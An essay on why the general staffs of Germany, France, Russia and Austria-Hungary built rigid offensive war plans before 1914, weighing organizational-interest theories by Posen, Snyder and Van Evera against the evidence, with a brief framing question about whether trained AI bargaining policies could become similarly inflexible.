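# Why militaries built rigid offensive war plans, and whether AI bargaining policies could become as rigid

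## What the war plans of 1914 were, and what made a plan rigid

A war plan is a prepared scheme for assembling, moving and using forces once a government orders war. In July 1914 Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary each had one, and each army meant to attack within weeks of the order. Leaders found the plans hard to alter during a crisis, and many historians hold that this helped a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia grow into a continental war. During the Cold War American officers built a nuclear war plan with some of the same features. Any agent that decides in advance how it will act in a dispute may be unable to change its response later. That would include an AI system whose training had fixed what it demands and what it refuses.

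### Mass armies, railways and staffs

In peacetime, a continental army of 1914 largely trained young men for two or three years and then sent them home as reservists. The French term of service was five years from 1872, three from 1889, two from 1905 and three again from 1913, according to Cosson (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (France)*. To fight a war, an army had to mobilize, which meant calling up its reservists, equipping them and moving the army to its assembly areas, mostly by rail. In their military convention of 1892, France promised 1.3 million men and Russia at least 700,000 to 800,000, according to Sergeev (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*.

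Nobody could improvise a mobilization. A reservist needed a depot that held his rifle and boots, his regiment needed trains, and each train needed a slot on a line shared with many other trains. An officer who wanted to send one corps to a different frontier had to find new slots for it and for everything it displaced. Track took years to lay, so the existing lines limited what a planner could promise. Russia, for example, had seven main lines to its western borders by 1914.

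War plans were prepared by the general staff, a body of officers that also advised the commander. *Pre-war Military Planning* (Seligmann 2019) traces the Prussian staff's reputation to the wars of German unification, which Prussia seemed to have won through meticulous preparation. Other countries then copied its methods, and France, which had lost to Prussia in 1871, adopted both the conscript army and the staff system. A staff's power varied by country. In Germany, the War Ministry decided the army's size and weapons, and the General Staff often lost arguments over these decisions. In Austria-Hungary, the chief of staff reported directly to the emperor, and neither the emperor nor his heir tried to scrutinize the war plans.

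General staffs competed to mobilize faster. In 1913 the Russian General Staff estimated that its army needed thirteen to fifteen days to mobilize, down from sixteen to eighteen two years earlier. It put the Germans at twelve days and the Austrians at sixteen. Russian troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan would need forty days to arrive. These estimates come from one interested party, but they show that a head start of a few days was a large share of the time an army needed to mobilize.

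### The four plans

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff from 1891, left his successor a memorandum, dated December 1905, for an attack on France through Belgium and the Netherlands that would bypass the French border fortresses. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein, 2021) describes the aim as destroying the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilization and then turning east. Helmuth von Moltke the younger, who took over in 1906, kept the outline but changed a good deal. He dropped the invasion of the Netherlands so that Germany could trade through Dutch ports if it was blockaded, and he put eight new divisions into the defence of Alsace-Lorraine. Avoiding the Netherlands narrowed his corridor, so he planned to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège at the very start.

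Historians still argue over how much of this was Schlieffen's. Terence Zuber pointed out that the memorandum called for 96 divisions in the west when Germany had 72, and concluded that it was a bid for a bigger army, not a war plan. Seligmann reports that few scholars accept his conclusion. According to an article in The Strategy Bridge, an online journal of strategy, Terence Holmes holds that Schlieffen wanted 48.5 corps and a war against France alone, whereas Moltke tried the sweep through Belgium with 34 corps and a second front. The dispute matters less for July 1914, because the plan in force was Moltke's, and under it most of the army went west.

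France's Plan XVII, drawn up by General Joseph Joffre and his staff, was mainly a plan of concentration. It fixed where the armies would assemble and left the commander-in-chief to decide what they did next. French leaders would not violate Belgian neutrality, partly because they wanted British support, so they were left with attacking through the difficult ground of Lorraine. Joffre attacked in Alsace and Moselle in August, and the offensives failed completely, according to his entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online.

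Russia had planned defensively as late as 1910. Mobilization schedule 18 of that year would have assembled the army well back from the frontier. Senior officers criticized it severely, and in 1912 the generals settled on a compromise, schedule 19, which called for simultaneous attacks northwest into German East Prussia and southwest against Austria-Hungary. Both attacks were to begin before general mobilization was complete. If Germany struck at France first (variant A), four armies would face Austria-Hungary and two would face Germany. If Germany came east (variant G), one of the four would go north. Sergeev notes that staff officers thought variant G less likely.

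Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of staff in Vienna, did not have enough troops for all his possible enemies. *Pre-war Military Planning (Austria-Hungary)* (Kronenbitter, 2016) describes how he divided about 48 infantry divisions into three groups. Minimal Group Balkan, with eight divisions, would face Serbia and Montenegro. A-Group, with at least twenty-eight, would go against Russia or Italy. B-Group, with four corps, could join either group. Conrad wanted this flexibility because he could not know whether Russia would come to Serbia's aid, but he planned to attack in either case.

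### The crisis, 23 July to 4 August

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the Austrian heir, in Sarajevo. Nearly four weeks of consultation followed, and then events moved quickly.

- 23 July: Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum with a forty-eight-hour limit.
- 25 July: Serbia accepts most of the terms. Austria-Hungary breaks off relations and orders partial mobilization. Russia begins preliminary measures that night and the next day, and France takes its own between 25 and 30 July.
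- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia.
- 29 July: Russia orders partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only.
- 30 July: Russia orders full mobilization.
- 31 July: Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization. Germany demands that Russia stop.
- 1 August: Germany and France order general mobilization, and Germany declares war on Russia. Kaiser Wilhelm II asks Moltke to send the army east only, and Moltke refuses.
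- 2 August: Germany demands free passage through Belgium.
- 3 August: Belgium refuses. Germany declares war on France.
- 4 August: German troops enter Belgium and make for Liège. Britain declares war on Germany.

The pace was due largely to a shared fear of starting late. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, collects statements from several capitals that a lead of one to three days could matter greatly. Joffre told the French cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists, once German preparations had begun, would lose France ten to twelve miles of territory. He may have been wrong, but ministers had no independent way to check the figure and only hours to decide.

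### Offensive, rigid, binding

Critics of the 1914 war plans tend to conflate three properties. A plan is offensive if the army is to attack first or early. It is rigid if nobody can change it without unacceptable consequences when circumstances differ from those the planners assumed. It is binding if it prevents political leaders from making a decision that belongs to them, above all whether to fight, against whom and when.

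Plan XVII was offensive but not especially rigid or binding. Joffre later claimed to have had "no preconceived idea, other than a full determination to take the offensive". He had a motive to say this, because his opening attacks had failed and he would not have wanted to be seen as having planned them in detail. But Cosson, who doubts some of Joffre's other postwar claims, also finds that the plan left him considerable latitude. Politicians constrained the soldiers on Belgium, the one point where the plan touched high policy.

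The German navy is the opposite case, because its plan was extremely rigid even though it waited for the enemy and forced no chancellor into war. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz prepared for a single decisive battle with Britain near Heligoland, off the German coast, on the assumption that the Royal Navy would blockade that coast at short range. In 1912 the British began planning a distant blockade instead. In a German war game the next year, the German fleet tried attacking in British waters and was annihilated. Stein finds that the navy never developed another plan. It had too few submarines for a different kind of war, because Tirpitz had long resisted building more.

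An arrangement can also bind leaders without fixing how their armies will fight. The Franco-Russian convention required both governments to start concentrating their armies if the countries of the Triple Alliance (Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy) mobilized. This settled a serious political question in advance, but each general staff could still rewrite its own operational plans, and the Russians did so repeatedly.

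Moltke's plan had all three properties. It was offensive, and it was detailed enough to set a destination for every day of the advance. It was also binding, for two reasons. First, in 1913 Moltke cancelled the Great Eastern Deployment, Germany's separate plan for sending the main army against Russia, and after that Germany could not in practice fight Russia without first fighting France. Second, the attack on Liège tied mobilization to war, because the Germans wanted to take the fortress before the Belgians could prepare its defence. Russia and France could, at least in principle, mobilize and then wait. Stein stresses that Germany's political leaders had explicitly approved the operational planning, so the generals did not impose it on unwilling civilians.

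The rigidity that mattered in 1914 appeared within days, after the first orders had gone out. Over the years, the plans had changed often. The French were on their seventeenth since the 1870s, and the Russians had switched from defence to attack within two years. Conrad's plan also let him choose where to send B-Group. But once B-Group had set off for Serbia in the last days of July, it could not simply turn round when Russia entered the war, because A-Group needed the railways to Galicia first.

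### The puzzle

All four armies planned to attack, although experience in recent wars seemed to weigh against it. Repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire had made it far more dangerous to cross open ground towards men in trenches. Van Evera lists the American Civil War, the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, the Boer War of 1899–1902 and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 as conflicts that had shown this. In South Africa, Boer farmers with Mauser rifles pinned down British regulars and sometimes scattered them. At Port Arthur, waves of Japanese infantry died in the wire. Reports from Manchuria described invisible enemies, trenches everywhere, and battles that went on day and night for a week and decided nothing.

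Before 1914 it was widely believed, against the evidence of recent wars, that attackers had the advantage. Van Evera calls this belief the cult of the offensive. Some of the reasoning behind it was very bad. Ferdinand Foch, later a marshal of France, claimed to prove that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires one shot a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each man fires ten shots a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because Foch ignored how many of the bullets would hit. A man in a trench is barely exposed and can shoot steadily, while a man running towards him is fully exposed and can hardly aim, so a faster rate of fire may well help the smaller, defending side more.

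Studies of particular armies suggest that Europe's officers did notice the lessons of these wars, although Van Evera writes that Europeans "largely overlooked" them. French observers analysed machine-gun fire in Manchuria in detail. The Germans expanded their heavy artillery because of what they had learned there, and Vienna had ample reports of what modern fire did to attacking troops. These armies mostly concluded that an attack would bring heavy losses but could still succeed, given enough guns and enough will. The Japanese, after all, had attacked and won. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a retired German general and popular writer, granted that defence was the stronger form of fighting but maintained that the side on the offensive did better in war as a whole. That is not absurd, since an army may have to take ground, or beat one enemy before another arrives, whatever the odds in a particular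 battle. The puzzle is therefore why officers in four countries with different enemies and different geography planned to attack even though they knew their losses would be heavy.

Scholars offer competing explanations for why militaries built rigid offensive plans. One is that attack served the armies' organizational interests (autonomy, prestige, budget and predictability), whether or not it benefited the state. Another is that armies followed routines, standard procedures that they did not decide afresh each time and that were built into railway timetables. A third is that the plans were deliberate strategy, chosen in response to alliances and a shifting balance of power. Other scholars point to military culture, the assumptions that officers absorbed and seldom examined, and to weak civilian control, meaning that political leaders lacked the power to know, shape and overrule military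 plans. Another possible explanation for the American nuclear plan is that the command system was so complex and fast that its operators could neither foresee everything it might do nor step in quickly enough to stop it.

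## The argument that offensive plans served the armies' own interests

Three American political scientists, Barry Posen, Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera, published versions of this argument in 1984. They argue that attack suited armies as organizations, so officers came to prefer it even where it served the state badly. They knew one another's work (Van Evera thanks the other two for comments on his drafts), so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. They also disagree on some important points.

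### Attack as a way to reduce uncertainty

Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) starts from organization theory, the study of how large bodies such as firms and ministries behave. Any large organization runs on routines, because thousands of people cannot work together if each decides afresh what to do. But a routine only works in the situation it was written for, so managers try to stop the situation from changing. For example, a firm signs long contracts with its suppliers, and a ministry defends its share of the budget. Armies have a harder time because the enemy is trying to wreck their routines and because they may go decades without finding out whether those routines work.

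Posen argues that armies have a reason to adopt an offensive doctrine, a settled teaching that they should win by attacking first or early. The side that attacks picks the time and place, so it can open the war with movements it has rehearsed. A defender has to wait, prepare for several possible attacks, and improvise against the one that comes. Attacking also keeps the enemy from carrying out his own plan, since he has to deal with an invasion before he can launch one. According to Miller (2005), in *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation*, a study of the United States Army, the political scientist Scott Sagan also argues that attacking denies the enemy his preferred offensive.

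Generals also see political interference as a source of uncertainty, such as when a minister wants to hold back a corps or delay a river crossing. Ministers find it harder to interfere with an attack than with a defence, because few civilians can follow an elaborate offensive plan and because stopping troops halfway may be more dangerous than letting them go on. According to Miller, Snyder gives the bluntest version of this claim, which is that armies want elaborate offensive doctrines because civilians will not meddle with what they do not understand. Posen argues that an army with such a doctrine will rarely give it up unless civilians intervene.

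One weakness of this theory is that attacking reduces uncertainty mostly in the plan, and less in the war itself. The attacker controls the first days of the war, but then he leaves his own railways behind and depends on roads, bridges and tracks that the enemy can destroy. Posen himself later pointed out that before 1914 the German army could add railway capacity on its own side of the Belgian border but none on the other side. A defender can keep using his own railways, so officers who simply wanted a predictable war could have made a decent case for a defensive plan. The theory better explains planning in peacetime, when the opening moves are the only part of a war that a staff can settle in detail.

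Posen restated his view of doctrine in 2015 and gave attack a smaller role in it. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, lists five sources of uncertainty that armies face in its summary of his essay: politics, possible intervention by the officials who supply their resources, the differing motives of their own members, the lack of realistic practice, and the nature of combat. Realistic practice is difficult because a large corps may have 90,000 people, and hardly any country has the space to manoeuvre several corps at once. Realistic exercises also kill soldiers, which a democracy at peace will not tolerate for long.

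Posen thinks an army's most frightening moment is the transition from peace to war, when people who have never fought must suddenly do so together. An agreed way of fighting can help them stay united even if it is partly wrong. This gives armies as much reason to stick to a plan as to favor attack. A staff officer who sees a flaw in the plan may reasonably fear that reopening the whole question would do more harm than the flaw.

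In the 2015 version, Posen also concedes that an army can protect its autonomy by writing the doctrine its government seems to want, since satisfied politicians have less reason to interfere. This weakens the earlier argument, because a government may well want a defensive doctrine, and the wish for autonomy would then push the army away from attack.

### How a convenient plan becomes a conviction

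Posen's argument leaves unclear how competent officers could persuade themselves that a doubtful attack would succeed. Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) takes up this problem for France, Germany and Russia. The bookseller Akademika's description of the book lists three sources of bias: parochial interests, preconceptions, and oversimplifying the analysis.

The parochial interests are autonomy, prestige, growth and wealth. In *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, an article published the same year, Snyder writes that officers learn to expect war, so they are inclined to strike before a rival grows stronger. They like offensive plans because these call for the least improvisation and leave the least for diplomats to do. An army that promises a short, cheap, victorious war also looks like a better use of public money than one that promises to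 defend its trenches until the enemy gives up.

A general staff has to simplify, because it cannot prepare for every combination of enemies, allies and seasons. It needs a rule that it can turn into timetables, such as "throw nearly everything at one enemy, then turn on the other" rather than "wait and see who attacks." The bias arises when the planners forget what they left out in simplifying.

Officers' preconceptions, which come from their schooling and their army's past, affect which evidence they find convincing. Schlieffen, for example, took his model from the victories of 1866 and 1870. An officer brought up on those campaigns who read reports of a bloody stalemate in Manchuria would probably conclude that both armies were badly led.

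The three biases reinforce one another. If a staff finds a serious flaw in its plan for a quick victory, abandoning the plan would mean telling the government that the army cannot do what it promised, redoing years of railway work, and contradicting what every officer learned at staff college. It is much easier to assume that the enemy will be slow or that the troops will march faster. The title of one of Snyder's chapters on Germany, "The 'Necessary' Is Possible", describes this reasoning well. In Snyder's account, worries about the German attack appear in earlier versions of the plan and disappear from later ones, although nobody had dealt with them.

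The process can also run across generations. The elder Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian army in 1866 and 1870, refused to plan a whole campaign in advance, and by the 1890s he thought the defender had the advantage. Schlieffen, who was less flexible, made the offensive standard teaching, and the officers who rose under him accepted that teaching as fact.

This account is plausible, but bias is hard to tell from honest error. An officer may back a risky attack because every alternative looks worse, and Snyder reports that the German staff defended its plan on these grounds. A staff shows signs of bias when it checks the alternatives more strictly than the plan it prefers. Snyder says the Germans did this too, when they gave up on defence after 1891 without reconsidering it and later set up war games to favour the attack.

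Snyder thinks that every army has some of this bias and that it does the most damage when relations between soldiers and civilians are bad, as they were in much of Europe before 1914. Armies had become more professional, but aristocrats still dominated the officer corps. Politicians increasingly came from other classes and knew little about military affairs, and officers did not trust them.

Bad relations between ministers and the army can affect war plans in two ways. If ministers never examine a plan, nobody outside the army will notice its convenient assumptions. If ministers interfere and officers feel that their institution is in danger, the officers can use plans and doctrine to defend it in a domestic dispute that has little to do with the enemy. An army that fears shorter terms of service, for instance, may insist that only an attack can win the war and that only long-serving troops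 can attack. The French army argued along these lines.

### Selling force to the public

Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, argues that armies want size, wealth, autonomy and prestige, and try to get them by persuading civilians to pay for force. Civilians will pay only if they believe they may need to use that force, so a public that accepts the argument for a large army has also accepted much of the argument for war. Van Evera rejects the older view that soldiers simply like war. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1835 that officers want wars because wars bring promotions, and the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued after the First World War that armies need wars to justify their existence. Van Evera finds no evidence that armies gain from war as organizations, or that they think they do, and he quotes a tsarist officer who complained that war "spoils the armies".

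Van Evera also explains why armies press their case harder than most agencies. Unlike a government lawyer, who can move to a private firm, an infantry officer has only one possible employer. Promotion is scarce and most officers retire in mid-life, so a growing army can save careers. He cites a 1971 study by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who found that the American armed forces had asked for 25 to 35 percent more than the president and Congress thought adequate in every year since the Second World War. A Japanese admiral, Suetsugu Nobumasa, said in 1934 that even war with the United States was acceptable "if it will get us a budget". Armies also control much of the information needed to contradict them.

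According to Van Evera, armies spread eight main misperceptions. They exaggerate how hostile other states are and how readily those states will side with a threatening state instead of uniting against it. They make conquest look easier and more profitable than it is. They overstate the advantage of moving first and the danger of letting an opportunity pass. They understate what war costs and are too optimistic about winning a war once it has begun. An army that repeats these claims long enough may start to believe them, which Van Evera calls blowback.

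His evidence that armies have no inborn taste for war is weaker than the rest. By what he calls "back-of-the-envelope accounting", soldiers have been somewhat more warlike than civilians, but the difference disappears once he removes the cases of blowback, in which armies "may well have" come to believe their own propaganda. These cases include Germany, Austria-Hungary, Serbia, Russia, Turkey and perhaps France before 1914, and Japan before 1941. But they are also the main cases in which officers pressed for war, and a follower of Schumpeter would count them all as evidence for the opposite view. Settling the matter would require records showing that the officers' views grew more warlike only after years of propaganda.

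Van Evera's theory of militarism, by which he means an army's use of its influence to spread such ideas through society, also covers few countries. He says that only Germany before 1914 and imperial Japan were fully militarist, and that France, Russia and Austria-Hungary were mildly so. Yet all four continental armies planned to attack in 1914. Military propaganda may explain much about the public mood in Germany, but it can hardly be the main reason for the French and Russian plans.

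### The five dangers of believing in attack

Van Evera's 1984 thesis of the cult of the offensive is mostly about what happens after the belief that attack is strong has spread. Drawing on work by Robert Jervis and others on how states make one another insecure, he lists five dangers that arise when attack really is strong, and argues that the mere belief in its strength had similar effects in 1914.

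- Governments follow more aggressive foreign policies. Conquest looks cheap, and they want territory and allies to protect them from neighbours who may be thinking the same way.
- The side that mobilizes or strikes first appears to gain more, so governments are tempted into preemptive war, in which each tries to get ahead of the other.
- Expected changes in the balance of power cause more alarm, so a state that is falling behind is tempted into preventive war while it can still win.
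- Diplomats take bigger risks, for example by presenting a rival with a fait accompli, because the possible gains are larger.
- Governments keep their plans and decisions more secret, because an enemy who discovers them can do more harm.

These dangers all arise because, when attack is strong, a small difference in strength produces a large difference in how much territory each side can take. For example, a two-day head start might give one army ten percent more men at the frontier for a week. If the other army is dug in behind wire and machine guns, the extra men achieve very little, and a minister can safely spend those two days negotiating by telegram. If the extra men can win a province, the delay is probably too risky.

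Van Evera similarly argues that a state's incentive to move first depends on three things: whether it can mobilize or attack in secret, how much doing so would change the ratio of forces, and how much valuable territory the new ratio would let it conquer or defend. If any of the three is missing, the state gains nothing by moving first. Faith in the offensive leads states to overestimate that territory, so they can see an incentive to move first where almost none exists.

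The dangers can also make one another worse. Germany kept its plan to seize Liège secret, so British leaders did not know that German mobilization meant war and saw less reason to restrain Russia from mobilizing first.

Snyder disputes part of this. He finds that no general staff believed a two-day lead would win the war. The armies assembled some way back from the frontier so that a surprise attack could not catch them, and they did not rush to mobilize when Austria-Hungary issued its ultimatum. He makes a partial exception for Russia, whose haste he attributes mainly to fear that Germany would overwhelm France first. Van Evera cites the generals' own statements, such as Joffre's warning to the French cabinet that each day of delay would mean losing miles of territory. But generals who wanted a minister to sign an order had reason to exaggerate the danger of waiting, so their statements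 are better evidence of what ministers heard than of what the generals believed.

Van Evera thinks that if European leaders had understood how strong the defence was, the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would in all likelihood have remained a minor disturbance. He adds that the cult of the offensive was central whether Germany was bent on expansion, in which case it encouraged the aggressors, or had more modest aims, in which case it frightened everybody. Both accounts are plausible, but a cause that fits two opposite histories is difficult to disprove. The explanation of where belief in the offensive came from is easier to test.

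### What the theory predicts

If offensive plans served the armies' own interests, we would expect armies with different enemies and terrain all to favour attack, even when their own exercises went badly, and to hide the details of their plans from ministers. We would expect the (preference for attack) to be strongest where civilians knew least about military matters. The theory would be weaker if armies that were free to choose prepared to defend, if civilians pushed offensive plans on reluctant soldiers, or if doctrine followed changes in the foreign threat while nothing changed at home.

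*Airpower and the Cult of the Offensive* (Carter, 1998) treats a military's preference for attack as normal and often useful. Carter, a major in the United States Air Force, uses the word cult only when the weaknesses of an offensive doctrine were apparent at the time, the organization had a chance to consider them, and it still refused to reform. He also warns against hindsight, because archives tend to preserve the predictions that came true and lose the equally confident ones that did not. In 1940, for example, the German air force underestimated how much radar helped the British fighters, but it had too little information to know better.

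The armies of 1914 meet the first two of Carter's conditions fairly clearly, since they had studied the fighting in Manchuria. Their record on reform is mixed, because they changed their ideas about how to attack but were much less willing to reconsider attacking at all.

Carter's own tests covered the British air force from 1918 to 1938, the Israeli from 1967 to 1973 and the American from 1953 to 1965. He concluded that cults of the offensive had influenced air doctrine. Because he chose only air forces that already had offensive doctrines, his study can show that an ordinary preference for the offensive sometimes becomes a cult, but not how often this happens.

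The political scientist Elizabeth Kier raises a more damaging objection. In Miller's summary, she argues that a defensive doctrine can bring an army just as much autonomy, budget and prestige as an offensive one. Van Evera's own examples support her. In the 1930s the United States Navy wanted a forward strategy in East Asia, which called for a large fleet, while the Army wanted to defend the continent, which called for large ground forces. In the 1950s the Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet nuclear weapons, while the Army and Navy were content with a much smaller deterrent. Each service backed the strategy that justified its own size, which for the Army of the 1930s was defence. Tirpitz also got his battle fleet with a plan to wait for the British to come to him.

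Self-interest alone doesn't explain why armies would prefer to attack. Budget and prestige can favour either attack or defence, depending on what a government will pay for and what the public admires. The wish for a predictable war favours attack more clearly, because only the attacker chooses the opening moves. Posen's version of the argument, which includes this wish, therefore holds up better against Kier's criticism than a version based on money alone.

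Evidence from other periods also limits the self-interest theory. Posen compared it with balance-of-power theory, which holds that states shape doctrine to meet foreign threats, in a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. According to MIT's summary of his book, balance-of-power theory was the more useful of the two. Miller reached a similar result for the United States Army, which changed its doctrine at least a dozen times in the twentieth century. Foreign pressures explain many of these changes, especially up to the middle of the Cold War. The Army used doctrine to shield itself from shifting government policy only later. However, the American case is weak evidence against the self-interest theory, because that army had strong habits of obedience to civilians and no aristocratic past. The theory should do best where civilian control was weak, as it was in much of Europe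 before 1914.

### Constant interests and changing plans

The argument is weakest at explaining why doctrine changed. Armies wanted autonomy, money and prestige in 1880 just as they did in 1912, so those interests alone cannot explain the change. Snyder says Germany's shift to an entirely offensive plan began with Schlieffen's appointment in 1891, France's in 1911 and Russia's in about 1912. Before their shifts, France had planned a moderate counter-offensive and Russia a defence.

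Snyder argues that the military preference for attack is constant, and that relations between soldiers and civilians determine how much influence it has. Some of the German evidence fits this argument. Van Evera reports that officers pressed Otto von Bismarck for preventive wars almost continually during his years in power. The officers' wishes did not change much after Bismarck fell in 1890, but no later chancellor stood up to the generals as he had.

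Snyder's argument may explain too much, since it says that both neglect and interference led armies to plan for attack. The German army had hardly any supervision, while the French army felt that it had far too much. Snyder does describe a case with a different result, which is France before the Dreyfus Affair, the scandal of the 1890s and 1900s over an officer wrongly convicted of treason. The civilians who managed the army then respected its needs and supported it on money and discipline, and its plans mixed attack with defence. The army's interests stayed the same, but its plans became extreme only after this relationship broke down. This comparison is probably the best evidence for Snyder's explanation.

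Russia fits the argument less well, because the tsar's government coordinated its generals no better in 1910, when the plan was defensive, than in 1912, when it was offensive. In between, the army continued to recover from its defeat by Japan, and its planners expected most German troops to go west. Snyder accepts that an attack on either Germany or Austria-Hungary would have made military sense. He blames weak civilian control only for Russia's attempt to attack both at once with too few men, which happened because nobody made the rival generals choose.

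Snyder also considers causes outside the individual army. General staffs read the same books and copied armies they admired, so an offensive doctrine in one country encouraged others to adopt one. In tense years, politicians listened more to soldiers and became readier to strike first. These causes help explain why several armies moved in the same direction within about twenty years, but they also shift weight from the interests of any one army to the international situation. The order of events in each country therefore matters a great deal. Snyder's explanation is stronger if civil-military relations worsened before the plans changed, and weaker if the plans changed when the military balance did.

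## How Germany, France and Russia came to plan for attack

Alfred von Schlieffen became chief of the German General Staff in 1891 largely by chance. His predecessor, Alfred von Waldersee, lost the post after criticizing the Kaiser's decisions in a war game, and Schlieffen was next in line. Snyder stresses this in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* because it suggests that no chancellor chose Schlieffen for his ideas; the civilians had not read his plans.

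### Germany: why France first

In 1890 the elder Moltke proposed dividing the German army equally between the western and eastern frontiers and standing on the defensive. The Spectator's *Plans of Attack* (1958), a review of Gerhard Ritter's history of the Schlieffen Plan, says instead that Schlieffen's predecessors contemplated a major offensive, mainly against Russia. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Moltke's plans of the 1880s had combined a defence in the west with a limited attack in the east. On either account Moltke, unlike Schlieffen, did not count on destroying one enemy before turning to the other.

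Schlieffen had reasonable grounds for choosing to attack France first. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Forrest Holmes, 1972), a study by an American reserve colonel, lists several. The Russians could retreat almost without limit. They had fortified the Narev river line in Poland, where Moltke had meant to attack, and better railways now let them assemble deeper inside their own country. The French mobilized faster, so they were the more urgent danger, and their army would be concentrated where the Germans could bring it to battle.

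Schlieffen's model was Cannae, where Hannibal surrounded a Roman army in 216 BC by closing in on both its flanks. Schlieffen lacked the men and the space to do the same to France, and French forts from Nancy to Belfort, with Switzerland beyond them, closed the southern side. He therefore settled for going round one flank, with a right wing seven times as strong as the left. If the French attacked the left wing, it would fall back and give up the upper Rhineland and even Baden, which would draw French troops away from the main battle. By 1897 he had concluded that the right wing had to go through Belgium.

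This explains why Germany would attack France first if it had to attack somebody, but not why Schlieffen gave up on defence. The frontier in Alsace-Lorraine was too narrow and too well fortified for a big German attack, but it was a poor place for a French one for the same reasons. War games at the turn of the century had shown a small German force holding it, which would have freed troops for the east. According to Snyder, the staff refused to consider this option after 1891, although Germany adopted Moltke's strategy in 1915.

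### What the war games showed

Schlieffen's own war games showed that a French commander could beat the German attack by moving troops along his own railways and massing them against the exposed German flank. Joffre stopped the real attack in September 1914 by doing much the same before the Battle of the Marne. Snyder adds that the games showed the Germans could also use their own railways to stop a Russian invasion in the same way.

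In 1912 the German General Staff played a war game of a full attack on Russia, after Austria-Hungary complained that it would get little German help in the east. The French overran Alsace-Lorraine before the Germans could win, a result that favoured the staff's plan to attack in the west. But Snyder reports that the staff had added Belgian and Dutch troops to the French attack and had cut the German defenders to an unrealistic number. Belgium would be at war with Germany only if Germany invaded it, and Germany had no reason to do so while attacking Russia. The staff was therefore treating Belgian opposition, which its western plan would cause, as a drawback of the eastern plan.

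However, *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, a comparison of German, British and Russian war games, follows historians who think that most of the German ones were training exercises. In one exercise in late 1905, for example, seven-eighths of the German army assembled in the east, but the staff's plans for a two-front war, drafted later that year, included no such deployment. The staff also gave these exercises a lower security classification than its real plans. An exercise in which a German attack failed therefore does not prove that the staff expected its actual attack to fail, and some of Snyder's evidence may be weaker than he thought.

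Halstead considers another game of 1905 a rigorous test of a developed plan, though one for a war against France alone. Schlieffen played it with only his most senior officers and commanded the German side himself. His right wing swept through Belgium to a line between Lille and Maubeuge, passed north of Verdun, and crossed the Seine west of Paris near Rouen. The other officers prepared four French counterattacks. They played three, reviewed the results, changed the French plans and played again. But Halstead also reports the historian Gerhard Gross's finding that Schlieffen deliberately left out the French response he thought most dangerous, a serious omission in a game meant to find out whether the plan would work. The records survived only by chance, in participants' private papers, so nobody can tell how often the staff tested its plans this way.

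In a British war game held the same year, the organizers assumed that Germany would enter Belgium only some months into a war, and with only about seven corps. Nothing in the play tested this assumption, but according to Halstead it stayed in British strategy for years. A staff can thus mistake a game's premise for a finding even when nobody has rigged the game, although the Germans seem to have rigged theirs in 1912.

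### The flaws that dropped out

Schlieffen and the younger Moltke both knew the plan's weaknesses. Supplies might not keep up with the right wing, the invasion of Belgium might bring in new enemies, and the Russians might attack before Paris fell. The French might also shift their army by rail, and Germany had too few troops. In Snyder's account, these worries dropped out of the later drafts.

Moltke attacked with about 30 percent fewer corps than Schlieffen had wanted. According to The Strategy Bridge's account of Terence Holmes's work, Moltke thought that initiative, surprise and speed would make up the difference. They might have helped, but the men still had to march just as far, with fewer troops to relieve them. According to Stein, the Germans broke off the offensive after six weeks partly because they had too few divisions and their troops were exhausted.

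The plan's assumption about Russia also became outdated. Schlieffen wrote his memorandum of December 1905 when defeat by Japan and a revolution had crippled the Russian army. From about 1910 German intelligence saw that Russia was becoming able to mobilize faster, which left less time to beat France. Stein describes the General Staff as greatly alarmed. It calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Russia would be too strong for Germany to have any prospect of victory. In response, Moltke pressed for a larger army and, in December 1912, said of a future war, "the sooner, the better". He did not reconsider whether to attack France first, and in 1913 he cancelled the eastern deployment plan that would have given him a choice. Neither he nor Schlieffen ever worked out the second half of the campaign, in which the army was to turn on Russia.

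Moltke also doubted that the war would be short. He wanted to stockpile supplies for a long one, but the War Ministry stopped him. He was still aware of the problems that had disappeared from his drafts. Wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation for the German plan, because Moltke did not fully believe in it. He seems to have kept it because he could see nothing better. The staff also argued for a quick attack on the grounds that the German economy could not survive a long war. This was a good reason to want a short war, but not evidence that Germany could have one.

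### Chancellors, foreign secretaries and Belgium

Schlieffen's memorandum deals with the neutrality of three countries in a few sentences. In the translation published by GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents, he expects that violating Luxembourg's neutrality will lead only to protests. He thinks Germany can negotiate a treaty with the Dutch, because they too will regard Britain as an enemy if it is allied with France. He thinks the Belgians will probably resist, and that their army will withdraw to Antwerp if the Germans advance north of the Meuse. These are largely diplomatic judgements that the foreign ministry would normally have made.

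The civilians had at least two chances to object. Bernhard von Bülow, chancellor in the first decade of the century, deferred to Schlieffen at once when he learned that the army meant to go through Belgium. Gottlieb von Jagow, foreign secretary in 1914, let the matter drop after Moltke sent him a memorandum. Snyder thinks they gave way partly because a quick, decisive war appealed to them too. But the plan did not suit their diplomacy. They wanted small gains from limited crises, as in Morocco, and the army could not mobilize for a limited crisis without starting a general war.

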